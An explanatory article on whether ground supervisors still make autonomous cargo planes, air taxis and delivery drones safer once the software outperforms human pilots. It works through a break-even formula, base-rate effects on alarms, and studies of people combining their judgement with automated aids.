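# Whether human intervention still adds safety once autonomous aircraft are more reliable than people

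## What does the supervisor of an autonomous aircraft do, and when does that add safety?

Software steers an autonomous aircraft along its route, keeps it clear of other traffic and lands it, with no pilot moving the controls. Companies are building three main kinds. Cargo aircraft are often existing small planes with new computers and sensors. Air taxis are mostly electric machines that take off vertically and carry a few passengers across a city. Delivery drones carry a parcel of a few kilograms to a customer's garden. In nearly every design, a person on the ground still watches the flight and can step in, partly because aviation rules require it.

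A supervisor is plainly worth having while the software is unreliable, because someone who catches even some of its frequent failures will probably prevent far more accidents than they cause. The case is less clear once the software crashes aircraft less often than a human pilot would. Few accidents then remain to prevent, and a supervisor who can step in can also cause an accident on a flight that was going well.

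Here, "the autonomy" means the onboard and ground software that flies the aircraft and makes its routine and emergency decisions. The supervisor is the person, usually on the ground, who monitors one or more autonomous aircraft and can intervene. An intervention is any action by the supervisor that changes what the autonomy would otherwise have done. Sending the aircraft a new route is an intervention, but approving a landing that would have gone ahead anyway is not.

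### What the autonomy does and what it leaves to a person

Two American companies, Reliable Robotics and Joby Aviation, have installed their autonomous flight systems in the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine propeller plane that often hauls freight to small airports. According to Ryan's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (2026), Reliable designed its system to manage taxi, take-off, cruise and landing. The system also combines the company's own radar with a collision-avoidance system from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and resolves traffic conflicts by itself, according to Albuquerque International Sunport's *Reliable Robotics, City of Albuquerque Aviation Department Partner to Enhance Aviation Safety* (2026). Joby's Caravan can land at unfamiliar airfields using onboard sensors and external imagery, and can take a new flight plan mid-mission,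 according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*.

The supervisor of an autonomous aircraft mostly watches, talks and decides. Air traffic controllers still speak to people, so somebody has to receive a clearance (a controller's permission to take off, climb or land) and see that the aircraft follows it. Reliable Robotics (2026) gives that job to a remote pilot, who is also responsible for the aircraft's safety. In an early test in February 2021, described in Reliable Robotics (2021), a remote pilot in Mountain View, California, instructed a Caravan more than 50 miles away to taxi, take off, manoeuvre and land, and spoke to nearby traffic through the aircraft's own radios. The word "pilot" is slightly misleading, because the person gave instructions while the autonomy worked the throttle and the control surfaces.

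Other tasks come up only when something goes wrong or the plan doesn't cover the situation. The software may prompt the supervisor for a decision that its designers left open, such as which of two airports to use when the destination closes. The supervisor may also choose a diversion unprompted after seeing a weather report, or command the aircraft to land at once. In some designs, mostly older military drones and small quadcopters, the supervisor can also fly the aircraft manually by remote control.

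A supervisor monitors and commands the aircraft over a data link, so they see only what the link carries, and each command arrives slightly late. Reliable Robotics uses both satellite networks and direct radio links, and favours direct radio around airports because delay matters most there. If the link fails, the aircraft has to manage alone, so designers must build automatic fallbacks. The aircraft may continue to its destination, divert to an airport chosen in advance or, if it is a small drone, come down. In December 2025, Reliable Robotics announced a NASA contract that includes flight tests of such procedures.

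The number of aircraft per supervisor also matters. A Caravan on a test flight has one remote pilot's full attention, but one person already watches several delivery drones at once, and operators of larger aircraft have a financial reason to do the same. The Air Current, a trade publication, notes that a pilot in a small aircraft costs a salary and takes up a seat that could earn money, and that many people doubt air taxis can grow profitably with pilots on board. Moving the pilot to the ground frees the seat, but operators save much of the salary only if that person supervises several aircraft.

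### Where the aircraft stand in late 2026

Joby's Caravan left Concord, California, on 8 September 2026 and had reached the Outer Banks of North Carolina by 16 September, according to Browning (2026), in *Joby completes autonomous coast-to-coast US flight*. Joby's own account, *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026), gives the distance as 3,199 miles, with stops along the way. A safety pilot, in the cockpit ready to take over, made no control inputs. Supervisors watched from California and from an air force base in South Carolina, up to 2,323 miles away. Safety pilots also never had to touch the controls in July 2025, when Joby ran daily flights among the Hawaiian islands from a ground station in Guam, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

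Those zero inputs are good evidence that the autonomy can do the hand-flying, but little evidence of how the trip would have gone with nobody on the ground. On the way across the country, the aircraft rerouted around severe weather and thunderstorms in real time, and Joby Aviation does not say whether the autonomy or a supervisor chose the new routes. Because the aircraft accepts new flight plans in mid-flight, people on the ground could have changed its path many times without anyone touching a control, and each change would have been an intervention.

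In mid-October 2026, Reliable Robotics flew its Caravan at Albuquerque International Sunport, which airlines and the military share. Ryan, drawing on an FAA announcement, notes that the agency did not specify whether a safety pilot was aboard. *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026), an investor-oriented article from Nexithon Technologies, reports that there was a safety pilot in the cabin and a second pilot in Mountain View, more than 700 miles away. According to Reliable Robotics, it also flew a Caravan with the cabin empty in 2023, while a remote pilot supervised from 50 miles away.

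The Albuquerque flight is part of the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, a federal trial programme that collects data on new kinds of aircraft for future rules. The programme's first remotely piloted test flight took place in Louisiana, where Elroy Air flew its Chaparral, a hybrid-electric cargo aircraft that takes off vertically. In the 31 August announcement, FAA (2026) called the aircraft "remotely piloted", while Elroy's chief executive called the flights "uncrewed, autonomous". Similarly, Ryan's headline calls the Albuquerque Caravan remotely piloted, while *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) calls it autonomous. Readers can't tell from either label who would make which decisions in an emergency.

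Ordinary service without a pilot on board is still some way off for aircraft of this size. Nexithon Technologies reports that Reliable Robotics expects its first approval to keep a pilot in the cockpit, and that its chief executive thinks moving that pilot to the ground is at least three years away. Before then, the company plans cargo flights under the trial programme and expects them to become the first regional cargo service by a large uncrewed aircraft in the United States. Until such services have run for years, the country will have no commercial accident record to show how much supervisors of these aircraft add to safety, so most of the evidence has to come from airliners, simulators and experiments.

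### Comparing the same fleet with and without a supervisor

Net safety is the number of accidents per flight that having a supervisor prevents, minus the number it causes, with all else equal. It is positive if a supervised fleet has fewer accidents per flight than an unsupervised fleet with the same aircraft, software, routes, weather and maintenance.

A fair comparison gives the unsupervised fleet its automatic fallbacks, including a default for every question the autonomy would otherwise refer to a person, and some other way of receiving controllers' instructions. Supervised aircraft need much of this too, because communication links fail. If the designers had instead written the autonomy to circle and wait whenever it needed an answer from a person, an aircraft with no supervisor would circle until it ran out of fuel. That accident would show only that the designers had counted on a supervisor.

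"All else equal" also excludes some effects that would matter to an airline. A company might spend the supervisors' salaries on better sensors instead, or its engineers might test the software less thoroughly because they know someone is watching. Either could change the number of accidents, but neither counts toward net safety as defined here.

Three invented flights show what to count. In the first, a cargo plane is about to land on a mountain airstrip where a fuel truck has stalled on the runway. The aircraft's sensors, facing a low sun, fail to detect the truck. The supervisor hears the driver calling on the airfield radio and tells the aircraft to break off the landing and climb away. Without the supervisor, the aircraft would have hit the truck. We call this a rescue, meaning an intervention that prevents an accident the autonomy would otherwise have had.

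Suppose a delivery drone's battery is draining faster than the software predicts. The falling voltage is on the supervisor's screen for six minutes, beside the displays for eleven other drones, but the supervisor never looks at it, and the drone comes down on a road. This is a missed failure, an accident that the supervisor had the chance to prevent and did not. The drone would have come down on the same road without a supervisor, so the accident doesn't change net safety. A supervisor who misses nearly every failure is a waste of money, but the misses don't make the fleet less safe than it would be unsupervised.

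The danger comes from flights like the third. An air taxi is two minutes from its landing pad when a fire warning appears for one of its motors. The autonomy checks the motor's temperature and current, finds both normal and continues. The supervisor sees a red light, distrusts the software's assessment and orders an immediate landing in a car park, where the aircraft hits a lamp post. This is an erroneous intervention, meaning it makes the outcome worse than leaving the autonomy alone. If the taxi had landed safely in the car park, the intervention would still have been erroneous because it stranded the passengers unnecessarily, but it would not have caused an accident.

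Judging an intervention to be a rescue or an error requires knowing what the aircraft would have done without it, which nobody can observe. The aircraft might have detected the truck a few seconds later and climbed away by itself. In that case the supervisor didn't prevent a collision, even if people in the control room felt that they had seen a rescue.

### Safer than a pilot, and safer alone

People in this debate often conflate the claim that the autonomy has fewer accidents than a human pilot with the claim that a human supervisor no longer improves the autonomy.

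The usual safety argument for autonomous aircraft supports only the claim that software is safer than pilots. In a white paper quoted by The Air Current, Wisk, an air-taxi developer backed by Boeing, cites a Boeing finding that human error is behind around 80% of aeroplane accidents and argues that autonomy will help to eliminate those errors. Even if that is right, it doesn't show whether the same software would do better or worse with a person watching it.

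Autonomy can be much safer than human pilots and still benefit from a supervisor. If, to use made-up numbers, human pilots have 50 accidents in ten million flights and the autonomy alone has 10, a supervisor who prevents four of those accidents and causes one on another flight brings the total down to 7. A supervisor who prevents one and causes three raises it to 12, which is still far fewer than human pilots have but more than the autonomy would have alone. A supervisor can also reduce safety when the autonomy is worse than human pilots. If the autonomy alone has 80 accidents, an overloaded supervisor on a poor link who prevents two and causes five raises the total to 83.

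Supervising is a different job from piloting and goes wrong in different ways. In the helicopter crash that killed Kobe Bryant and eight others in January 2020, which The Air Current discusses, the pilot kept flying by sight into cloud, became disoriented and lost control. A supervisor at a desk cannot lose control of an aircraft that way, but also cannot feel a vibration or smell smoke, and may have been thinking about another aircraft ten seconds earlier. The accident record of pilots is therefore a poor guide to how many accidents a supervisor would prevent or cause.

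### The two views

Someone can accept that people sometimes save aircraft and still think supervision will eventually do harm. A supervisor can rescue only a flight that is heading for an accident, and better software leaves fewer of those, but a mistaken command can wreck any flight, including the great majority that are going well. So each improvement in the autonomy reduces the good a supervisor can do, while the exposure to mistaken commands stays almost as large. The remaining failures are also likely to be hard ones, fast or confusing enough to have defeated very good software, and the supervisor who has to handle them will have watched thousands of uneventful flights and hardly ever had to act. On this view, past some level of reliability, keeping a supervisor reassures people but causes more deaths than it prevents.

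Those who hold the opposite view point out that accidents are investigated and counted, while problems that people resolve leave almost no record. In a paper reported by The Air Current, Jon Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at NASA's Langley Research Center, cites observations that pilots intervened to manage a malfunction on 20% of the ordinary airline flights observed. Extrapolating from that rate gives more than 157,000 interventions that keep flights safe for every accident that kills someone or destroys an aircraft and to which pilot error contributes. Holbrook concludes that humans are "a significant source of successful system performance", and that removing them would also remove that contribution.

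Defenders of the supervisor can further argue that the autonomy's reliability is an estimate based on conditions somebody thought to test. The remaining accidents will come disproportionately from situations nobody imagined, where the software may not detect that anything is wrong. Even a supervisor who is less reliable than the software can help there if the two fail on different occasions. If a fault in a software update brings down one drone, a supervisor can also order every other drone with that update to land, since they all have the same fault. Training, better displays and limits on what a supervisor may command could also reduce the harm from supervision by making erroneous interventions rarer.

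Both sides can accept the same way of counting supervisors' rescues and errors, and that better autonomy leaves fewer flights to rescue. They disagree about whether supervisors can still rescue a useful share of the remaining failures, and whether supervisors' own errors can be made to fall as fast as the software's.

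## How is the break-even point calculated?

Suppose that a fraction q of a fleet's flights would end in an accident if nobody supervised them, and the rest, 1 − q, would land safely. A supervisor has probability r of rescuing a flight that would have ended in an accident, and probability h of causing an accident on a flight that would have landed safely.

Per flight, the supervisor therefore prevents q × r accidents and causes (1 − q) × h, so

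net safety = q × r − (1 − q) × h

The supervisor makes the fleet safer as long as q × r is larger than (1 − q) × h. Dividing both by r and by 1 − q puts the autonomy on the left and the supervisor on the right:

q / (1 − q) > h / r

The break-even point is the value of q at which the two sides are equal, h / (r + h). Accidents are so rare in aviation that 1 − q is practically 1 and h is much smaller than r, so the break-even point is very nearly h / r.

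This condition does not include the accident rate of human pilots, so the supervisor's value does not suddenly change when the autonomy becomes safer than a pilot.

Both r and h are above zero in practice. In *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, Sheridan and Nadler (2006) reviewed 37 failures, many of them in aircraft. They concluded that switching off the automation in an emergency had sometimes led to disaster because the manual recovery was wrong or too slow. Leaving it on had also led to disaster when the automation couldn't cope. The rates can't be estimated from a collection of failures, though, because it leaves out the flights on which either choice worked.

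### An invented fleet

The value of h is how often the supervisor intervenes on a flight that didn't need it, multiplied by how often such an intervention ends in an accident. For illustration, suppose the supervisor rescues half of the flights that are heading for an accident, so r is 0.5. Suppose also that there is one unneeded intervention per 1,000 flights, and that one in 1,000 of those interventions ends in an accident. Then h is one in a million, and the break-even point is about two in a million.

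| Accidents per million flights, autonomy alone | Prevented by the supervisor | Caused by the supervisor | Accidents per million flights, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |

At 10 accidents per million flights, the supervisor prevents five and causes one, so is clearly worth having. At one accident per million, the supervisor prevents only half an accident but still causes one. However much the software improves after that, the supervised fleet can't get below the one accident per million that the supervisor causes.

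Rescuing more flights can at most halve the break-even point. A supervisor who saved every flight heading for an accident (r = 1, the maximum) would lower it from 2 in a million to 1 in a million. Making unneeded interventions ten times rarer, or ten times less dangerous, would lower it to 0.2 in a million.

At the break-even point, this supervisor makes 1,000 unneeded interventions for every rescue. The supervisor still does no net harm because nearly all of the unneeded interventions cause at most a delay. We therefore learn little from how often a supervisor is wrong unless we also know how dangerous the mistakes are.

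The danger depends heavily on timing. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that qualitative discussion alone can't settle whether the person or the computer should have the final say, and describes a mathematical model of an engine failure during take-off. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is still below a certain decision speed and to continue otherwise. The pilots have one or two seconds to notice the warning, judge the situation and begin to stop. In the model, the warning may be false and the pilots may misread what is happening. Stopping for a false warning at walking pace delays the flight by a few minutes, but doing so above the decision speed can put the aircraft off the end of the runway. The "one in 1,000" figure for the invented fleet is an average over moments as different as these.

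It is also a guess, as are the other two inputs, so the break-even point is uncertain even though the formula is exact. If unneeded interventions were ten times more common and each were ten times more dangerous, h would be 100 times larger and the break-even point would be about 200 in a million.

Doctors make the same calculation for preventive drugs. Everyone who takes the drug risks side effects, but only those who would otherwise have fallen ill can benefit. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived the probability of disease below which a doctor should withhold treatment. In their simplest model, this threshold is h / (r + h), where r is now the benefit of treating a sick patient and h is the harm of treating a healthy one.

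The result can also be expressed like medicine's "number needed to treat", which is the number of patients who must take a drug to spare one of them the illness. According to *When should an effective treatment be used?*, clinicians should treat when that number is below the level at which the therapy's risk equals its benefit. In the invented fleet, a supervisor has to watch 200,000 flights per rescue if the autonomy alone would have 10 accidents per million flights, and 2 million flights per rescue if it would have one. Since the supervisor causes about one accident per million flights, they must rescue at least one flight per million to justify being there.

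### Adding the costs of mistakes

Counting accidents leaves out the other consequences of a mistake. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a more general criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion is to choose whichever has the higher expected value, which is the average result with each outcome weighted by its probability. The calculation uses the prior probability of a failure (how likely one is before anyone has looked at the evidence), the probabilities that the person and the machine will each miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, and the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones.

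With those ingredients, the expected cost of either detector on one flight is

p × (miss rate) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm)

where p is the prior probability of failure and each cost is the extra cost compared with making the right decision.

In a hypothetical example, a person and a program can each watch an air taxi for motor fires. The person misses 10% of fires and orders a needless landing on one flight in 100. The program misses 30% of fires but orders a needless landing on only one flight in 1,000. If missing a fire is 1,000 times as bad as a needless landing, the person is the better choice when more than about 45 flights per million have a fire, and the program is better when fires are rarer than that. As fires become rarer, misses matter less, and the detector that raises fewer false alarms becomes the better choice.

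The break-even point depends as much on how harmful each error is as on the error rates. If missing a fire is 10,000 times as harmful as a needless landing, the break-even point for switching to the program is about 4.5 fires per million flights instead of 45.

The break-even condition is a special case of this comparison. Removing the supervisor means missing every failure but raising no false alarms, whereas a supervisor who is present misses a fraction 1 − r of the failures and sometimes intervenes unnecessarily. If a missed failure counts as one accident and an unneeded intervention as a thousandth of an accident, the comparison gives the same answer as the table. An airline could add the price of delays and stranded passengers, and would then probably want to remove the supervisor sooner than if it counted only accidents. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected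 value, which might suit someone who cares more about avoiding a single catastrophe than about the average.

The break-even calculation can leave a person with nothing useful to decide, as an example from outside aviation shows. In *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a control-room operator gets an alert that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Going to look wastes 750 shekels if the container is empty, and starting to clean costs 5,040 if it still holds milk. Going to look is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that there is still milk inside is above about 13%. The alert is so accurate, and the operator's suspicion so unreliable, that the chance stays below that level even when the operator suspects the alert is false, so the operator should always obey it.

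An aircraft supervisor has more reason to act on a suspicion, because a crash is far more than seven times as bad as a needless diversion. Suppose, as in the invented fleet, that an unneeded intervention has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, and that intervening on a flight heading for an accident prevents it half the time. The supervisor should step in whenever the chance of an accident is above about one in 500. That threshold is low, but when accidents are extremely rare, most things that look alarming on a screen still fall below it.

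### Why most alarms are false

A supervisor usually acts on an alarm, which may be a warning light or their own unease. The base rate is how often the dangerous event happens. When it is very low, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms, because safe situations far outnumber dangerous ones.

Parasuraman and Hancock calculate how often a car's collision warnings would be true, in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). Their detector catches 99.23% of impending collisions and gives a false alarm in only 0.5% of safe situations. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, a million situations include 1,000 dangerous ones, of which the detector catches about 992. It also gives about 4,995 false alarms in the 999,000 safe situations, so only one alarm in six is true. If one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, about one alarm in 50 is true.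 Making the detector sensitive enough to catch 99.9% of the dangerous situations lowers that to one in 286, because the change adds many more false alarms than true ones.

Autonomous aircraft would be a much harder case. If that detector checked each flight once and the autonomy alone would have one accident per million flights, only about one alarm in 5,000 would be true. A supervisor who acted on every alarm would make about 5,000 unneeded interventions per million flights. If one in 1,000 of those ended in an accident, the supervisor would cause five accidents to prevent at most one. Ignoring every alarm would prevent none, so the supervisor is useful only if they can tell the rare true alarm from the false ones.

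Parasuraman and Hancock think people will heed alarms only if more than half of them are true. With one accident per million flights, even half of the detector's alarms would be true only if it raised about one false alarm per million flights, instead of the roughly 5,000 it raises now.

Designers usually make alarms sensitive instead, because they assume a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found some support for this. They had student pilots keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. An imperfect alert helped them. One version gave four false alerts for every miss, and another gave equal numbers of each. With the first version, the pilots complied less with the alerts but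 judged the traffic more accurately and did better at the flying task.

That result probably doesn't apply to very reliable autonomy. More than half of the aircraft on the students' display were on course for a conflict, so about 70% of the alerts were true even in the version with more false ones. We can't tell from this how the students would have behaved if only one alert in 5,000 had been true. Wickens and Colcombe note that a low base rate raises the number of false alarms, and that in some air traffic control systems well over half of the conflict alerts may be false.

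*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes how an ideal supervisor would take all this into account. The supervisor combines the prior probability with the automation's verdict using Bayes' law, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and then sets the threshold for acting that gives the best expected value. In the invented fleet, the supervisor should step in when the chance of an accident reaches one in 500. If the autonomy alone would have 10 accidents per million flights, the supervisor needs evidence about 200 times as likely on a flight heading for an accident as on a safe one. If it would have one accident per million, the evidence must be 2,000 times as likely.

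Someone who made this adjustment perfectly would never do net harm. They would intervene less as the software improved, so h would fall along with q. In the limit they would never intervene, which is no worse than having no supervisor. So the break-even point exists because real people don't adjust enough. Research that Sheridan and Nadler review gives good reason to expect this, because people often neglect base rates and tend to treat very small probabilities, such as one in 100,000 and one in 100 million, as much the same. A supervisor who thinks of every modern aircraft as "very safe" will react to a red light the same way after the software becomes ten times safer.

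### What the simple model assumes

The formula treats r as fixed while the autonomy improves, but r probably falls, because better software removes the easy failures first and people watch reliable machines less closely. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) describes a baggage-screening experiment with 18 people. The improvement that people added to the software's performance shrank from about 70% to 11% as the software's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%.

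As r falls, the break-even point rises, so the supervisor stops helping sooner. If r dropped from 0.5 to 0.1 in the invented fleet, the break-even point would rise from 2 to 10 accidents per million flights. At 5 accidents per million flights, the supervisor would then prevent half an accident and cause one, but an engineer who had measured r on early, unreliable software would think the supervisor was still useful.

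The formula also holds h fixed, so its break-even point could be too low or too high. Supervisors who rarely intervene may get clumsier at it, which would make each unneeded intervention more dangerous and raise the break-even point. They may also come to trust the software and intervene less often, which would lower it. Only the ratio of h to r matters, so a bored supervisor who makes half as many rescues and causes half as many accidents has the same break-even point as before, but less effect on the fleet's safety.

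Workload can also change r and h. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) models an operator whose rates of correct detections and false alarms depend on how many tasks they have at once, so values from a trial with one aircraft per supervisor can't simply be reused for a supervisor with twelve. If the extra aircraft make the supervisor slower to notice failures and more likely to misread them, the break-even point rises.

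The calculation also assumes that flights are independent, so that each rescue saves one aircraft and each error harms one. A supervisor who sees a drone fail after a software update and grounds the others may prevent several accidents. Counting only the first drone understates the supervisor's value and puts the break-even point too high. But a supervisor can also send one bad command to a dozen aircraft, or divert one aircraft into the path of another, and leaving out those accidents puts the break-even point too low. Which effect is larger depends on how many aircraft a single command can reach and how quickly the supervisor could reverse it.

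Finally, the formula counts all accidents as equal. Suppose supervisors mostly prevent fatal crashes, and the accidents they cause are mostly scrapes during needless landings. If a prevented accident is on average ten times as bad as one the supervisor causes, the break-even point in the invented fleet falls from 2 in a million to 0.2 in a million. If the accidents the supervisor causes are worse, it rises. Needless precautionary landings do seem likely to produce milder accidents than the failures they are meant to avoid, which would favour keeping the supervisor for longer. But the formula also omits cases in which a supervisor turns a survivable crash landing into a fatal one, and including them would raise the break-even point.

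## Can a less accurate person improve the decisions of a more accurate machine?

The supervisor of a reliable autonomous aircraft will usually be less accurate than its software, but may still be useful if the two fail on different occasions.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that adding an imperfect AI system to a human researcher can improve laboratory safety. If the researcher notices 80% of hazards, the AI system notices 70%, and their misses are independent, together they notice 94%, because both miss only 6% (20% × 30%). Even a tired researcher who notices only half of the hazards would halve the number that the AI system misses. The arithmetic is the same if we add an imperfect person to a machine.

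The 6% figure counts only misses. It depends on the pair acting correctly whenever either of them notices something, and it leaves out false alarms from both. Radpour treats a false alarm as mere friction, which is fair when it only prompts a researcher to look again, but it is riskier for a supervisor to divert an aircraft because of one.

Independence is also a strong assumption. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses an older result from software engineering that the chance of two checkers both missing a fault is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both. For example, haze that hides a runway from an aircraft's camera also hides it from a supervisor watching the camera's picture. Suppose half of the hazards are easy and half are hard. The machine misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, while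 the person misses 5% and 35%. On average they still miss 30% and 20%, but both miss the same hazard 9% of the time, rather than the 6% expected if their misses were independent.

Ghanem points out that a person who sees the machine's answer before forming a view is even less independent. In an experiment reported in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people were worse at detecting cancers when the computer's advice was wrong than when it gave none, so the machine's errors can cause some of the person's errors.

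### When is it right to overrule the machine?

If the two checkers disagree, somebody has to decide which of them is right. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a paper first presented in 1989, show how much depends on this. In their example, a computer gives the right answer 70% of the time and an unaided person 60% of the time. The person considers each piece of advice and rejects half of it, with no idea which half is bad. Having used up time on the advice, they then get only 40% of the rejected problems right. The pair's accuracy is

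0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

which is worse than the machine or the person would have managed alone.

Now suppose the person has some idea when the machine is wrong, and accepts 70% of its good advice but only 30% of its bad advice. Out of 100 decisions, the machine gets 70 right and the person keeps 49 of those. The person rejects the other 21 good decisions along with 21 of the 30 bad ones, and gets 40% of those 42 right, or about 17. Together they are right 66 times out of 100, which is 11 more than when the person rejected advice at random but 4 fewer than if the person accepted everything.

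The same equation gives the amount of discrimination that the person needs. Let m be the machine's accuracy and u the person's accuracy on the decisions they take over. Overruling a wrong decision gains something only if the person then gets it right, and overruling a right decision loses something only if the person then gets it wrong. The pair therefore beats the machine only if

(chance of rejecting a wrong decision) / (chance of rejecting a right one) > m(1 − u) / ((1 − m)u)

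With m at 70% and u at 40%, the person must be 3.5 times as likely to reject a wrong decision as a right one. The person in the example was only 2.3 times as likely (70% against 30%), so they made the machine's decisions worse. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the required ratio is about 150, and at 99.9% it is about 1,500. Someone who caught half of the 99.9% machine's errors could reject at most one in 3,000 of its correct decisions without making its decisions worse overall.

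This restates the break-even condition in terms of individual decisions. The person Lehner and colleagues describe spoils 60% of the good decisions they take over. At one accident per million flights, that would make the required ratio about 1.5 million. The required ratio in the invented fleet was only about 2,000, because most needless interventions end safely.

People can also improve the result by recognising which problems they are likely to get wrong. Lehner and colleagues consider someone who can tell 70% of the time whether they would solve a problem unaided, and who uses the machine's answer when they expect to fail. If this judgement takes no time and the person's errors are independent of the machine's, the pair is right 74% of the time, which is better than the machine alone.

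Such gains disappear when the person and the machine share weaknesses. Suppose the person who accepts 70% of good advice and 30% of bad advice would be right 60% of the time answering alone. If their errors are independent of the machine's, the pair gets 74% of decisions right. If the person can solve only problems that the machine also solves, the pair gets 67% right, because every decision the person overrules was either already right or one they cannot correct.

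A supervisor can't reliably avoid the problem by intervening only when they feel very sure. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) assumes that both parties are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which someone gives an 80% chance, 80% turn out that way. It proves that any fixed rule for combining their two probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will still sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule nearly always follows the same party.

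Suppose a supervisor is 95% sure on each of 100 flights that a fault needs action. The supervisor is calibrated, so 95 of the flights do have such a fault. If the autonomy has already detected all 95 and is dealing with them, the two disagree only about the other five flights, and the supervisor is wrong about every one. Confidence based on all flights is therefore a poor guide to who is right in a disagreement.

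Peng and colleagues allow one exception, when either the person or the machine is certain and calibrated and can therefore safely overrule the other. A person could thus defer to the machine except when it is obviously wrong. Otherwise, the two must make independent errors, or someone needs data on how they behave together to learn when the person tends to be right and the machine wrong. Such data will be scarce for very reliable aircraft.

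### How much can a weaker detector add?

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well someone can tell two situations apart from how readily they raise an alarm. Suppose that the evidence of trouble on a flight amounts to a single number. Safe flights scatter around one average, failing flights scatter around a higher one, and the detector raises an alarm above some threshold. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. It can be calculated from the results as

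d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms, but leaves d-prime unchanged. A d-prime of 0 means guessing. If safe and failing cases are equally common and the threshold is halfway between the averages, a d-prime of 1 corresponds to being right 69% of the time, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%.

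*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) calculates the best that a person could do with a yes-or-no alert and some evidence of their own. If the person and the machine each have a d-prime of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. But a person with a d-prime of 1 can raise a machine with a d-prime of 2 only to about 2.06, which increases accuracy from 84.1% to 84.8% when cases that do and don't warrant an alert are equally common. Even these gains assume that the two have independent information and that the person gives the alert exactly the weight it deserves.

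The weight matters because the alert should change how much further evidence the person needs. After an alert from a good machine, a little evidence should convince them that something is wrong, and without an alert they should need a lot. Someone who undertrusts the machine adjusts too little. Meyer and Kuchar find that if the machine is a much better detector than the person, undertrust makes the pair perform worse than the machine alone, and only a narrow range of trust gives any benefit. A supervisor who defers slightly too little to excellent software can therefore do harm. Too much trust only brings the pair back to the machine's own performance.

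Earlier experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review suggest that when an alert is informative, people usually adjust in the right direction but slightly too little. People in these experiments also gave some weight to worthless alerts.

How much a person adds also depends on the machine's settings. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person and an automatic alarm, like those on flight decks and in power-plant control rooms, as two noisy detectors with partly overlapping information. In their model, the alarm threshold that works best for the machine alone is not the best one for the pair. They conclude that designers could improve the pair's performance considerably by choosing the threshold to suit the person's workload. An engineer who perfects the autonomy before adding a supervisor may therefore get less benefit from that supervisor than is theoretically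 possible.

### What people do with a very accurate aid

Jason McCarley and colleagues have measured how far real people fall short of these limits. For *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments in which just over 100 people judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The mix was 52% to 48%, so the task was hard. In some blocks of trials, an aid gave its verdict first. The participants knew that it was right 93% of the time, which is a d-prime of 3.

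The participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the aid. Copying the aid would have made them right about 93% of the time, and an ideal combination of the two judgements about 96%. Their d-prime with the aid was 0.29 lower than if the decision had been left to whichever party was better, and 1.0 lower than with the ideal combination. Combining the judgements could therefore have improved on the machine's accuracy, but the participants did worse than the machine.

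Two obvious remedies made no clear difference. In the first and third experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, so people could in principle disagree with it only when that evidence was weak. They did no better than people in the second experiment, who saw only "blue" or "orange". In the third experiment, participants also gained five points for a correct answer and lost five for a wrong one, which had little effect.

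The shortfall tends to grow with the machine's accuracy. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. The two better aids improved people's performance, but people came closest to the ideal with the worst one, because ignoring a poor aid is nearly the right thing to do. In *Leaving money on the table*, an experiment with 127 people, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) also found the largest shortfall when the aid was most reliable and the task most difficult. A supervisor whose software fails only in confusing situations is in a similar position.

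People may have particular trouble combining their judgements with a machine's. McCarley (2020) reports in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that people combined their judgements with an automated aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

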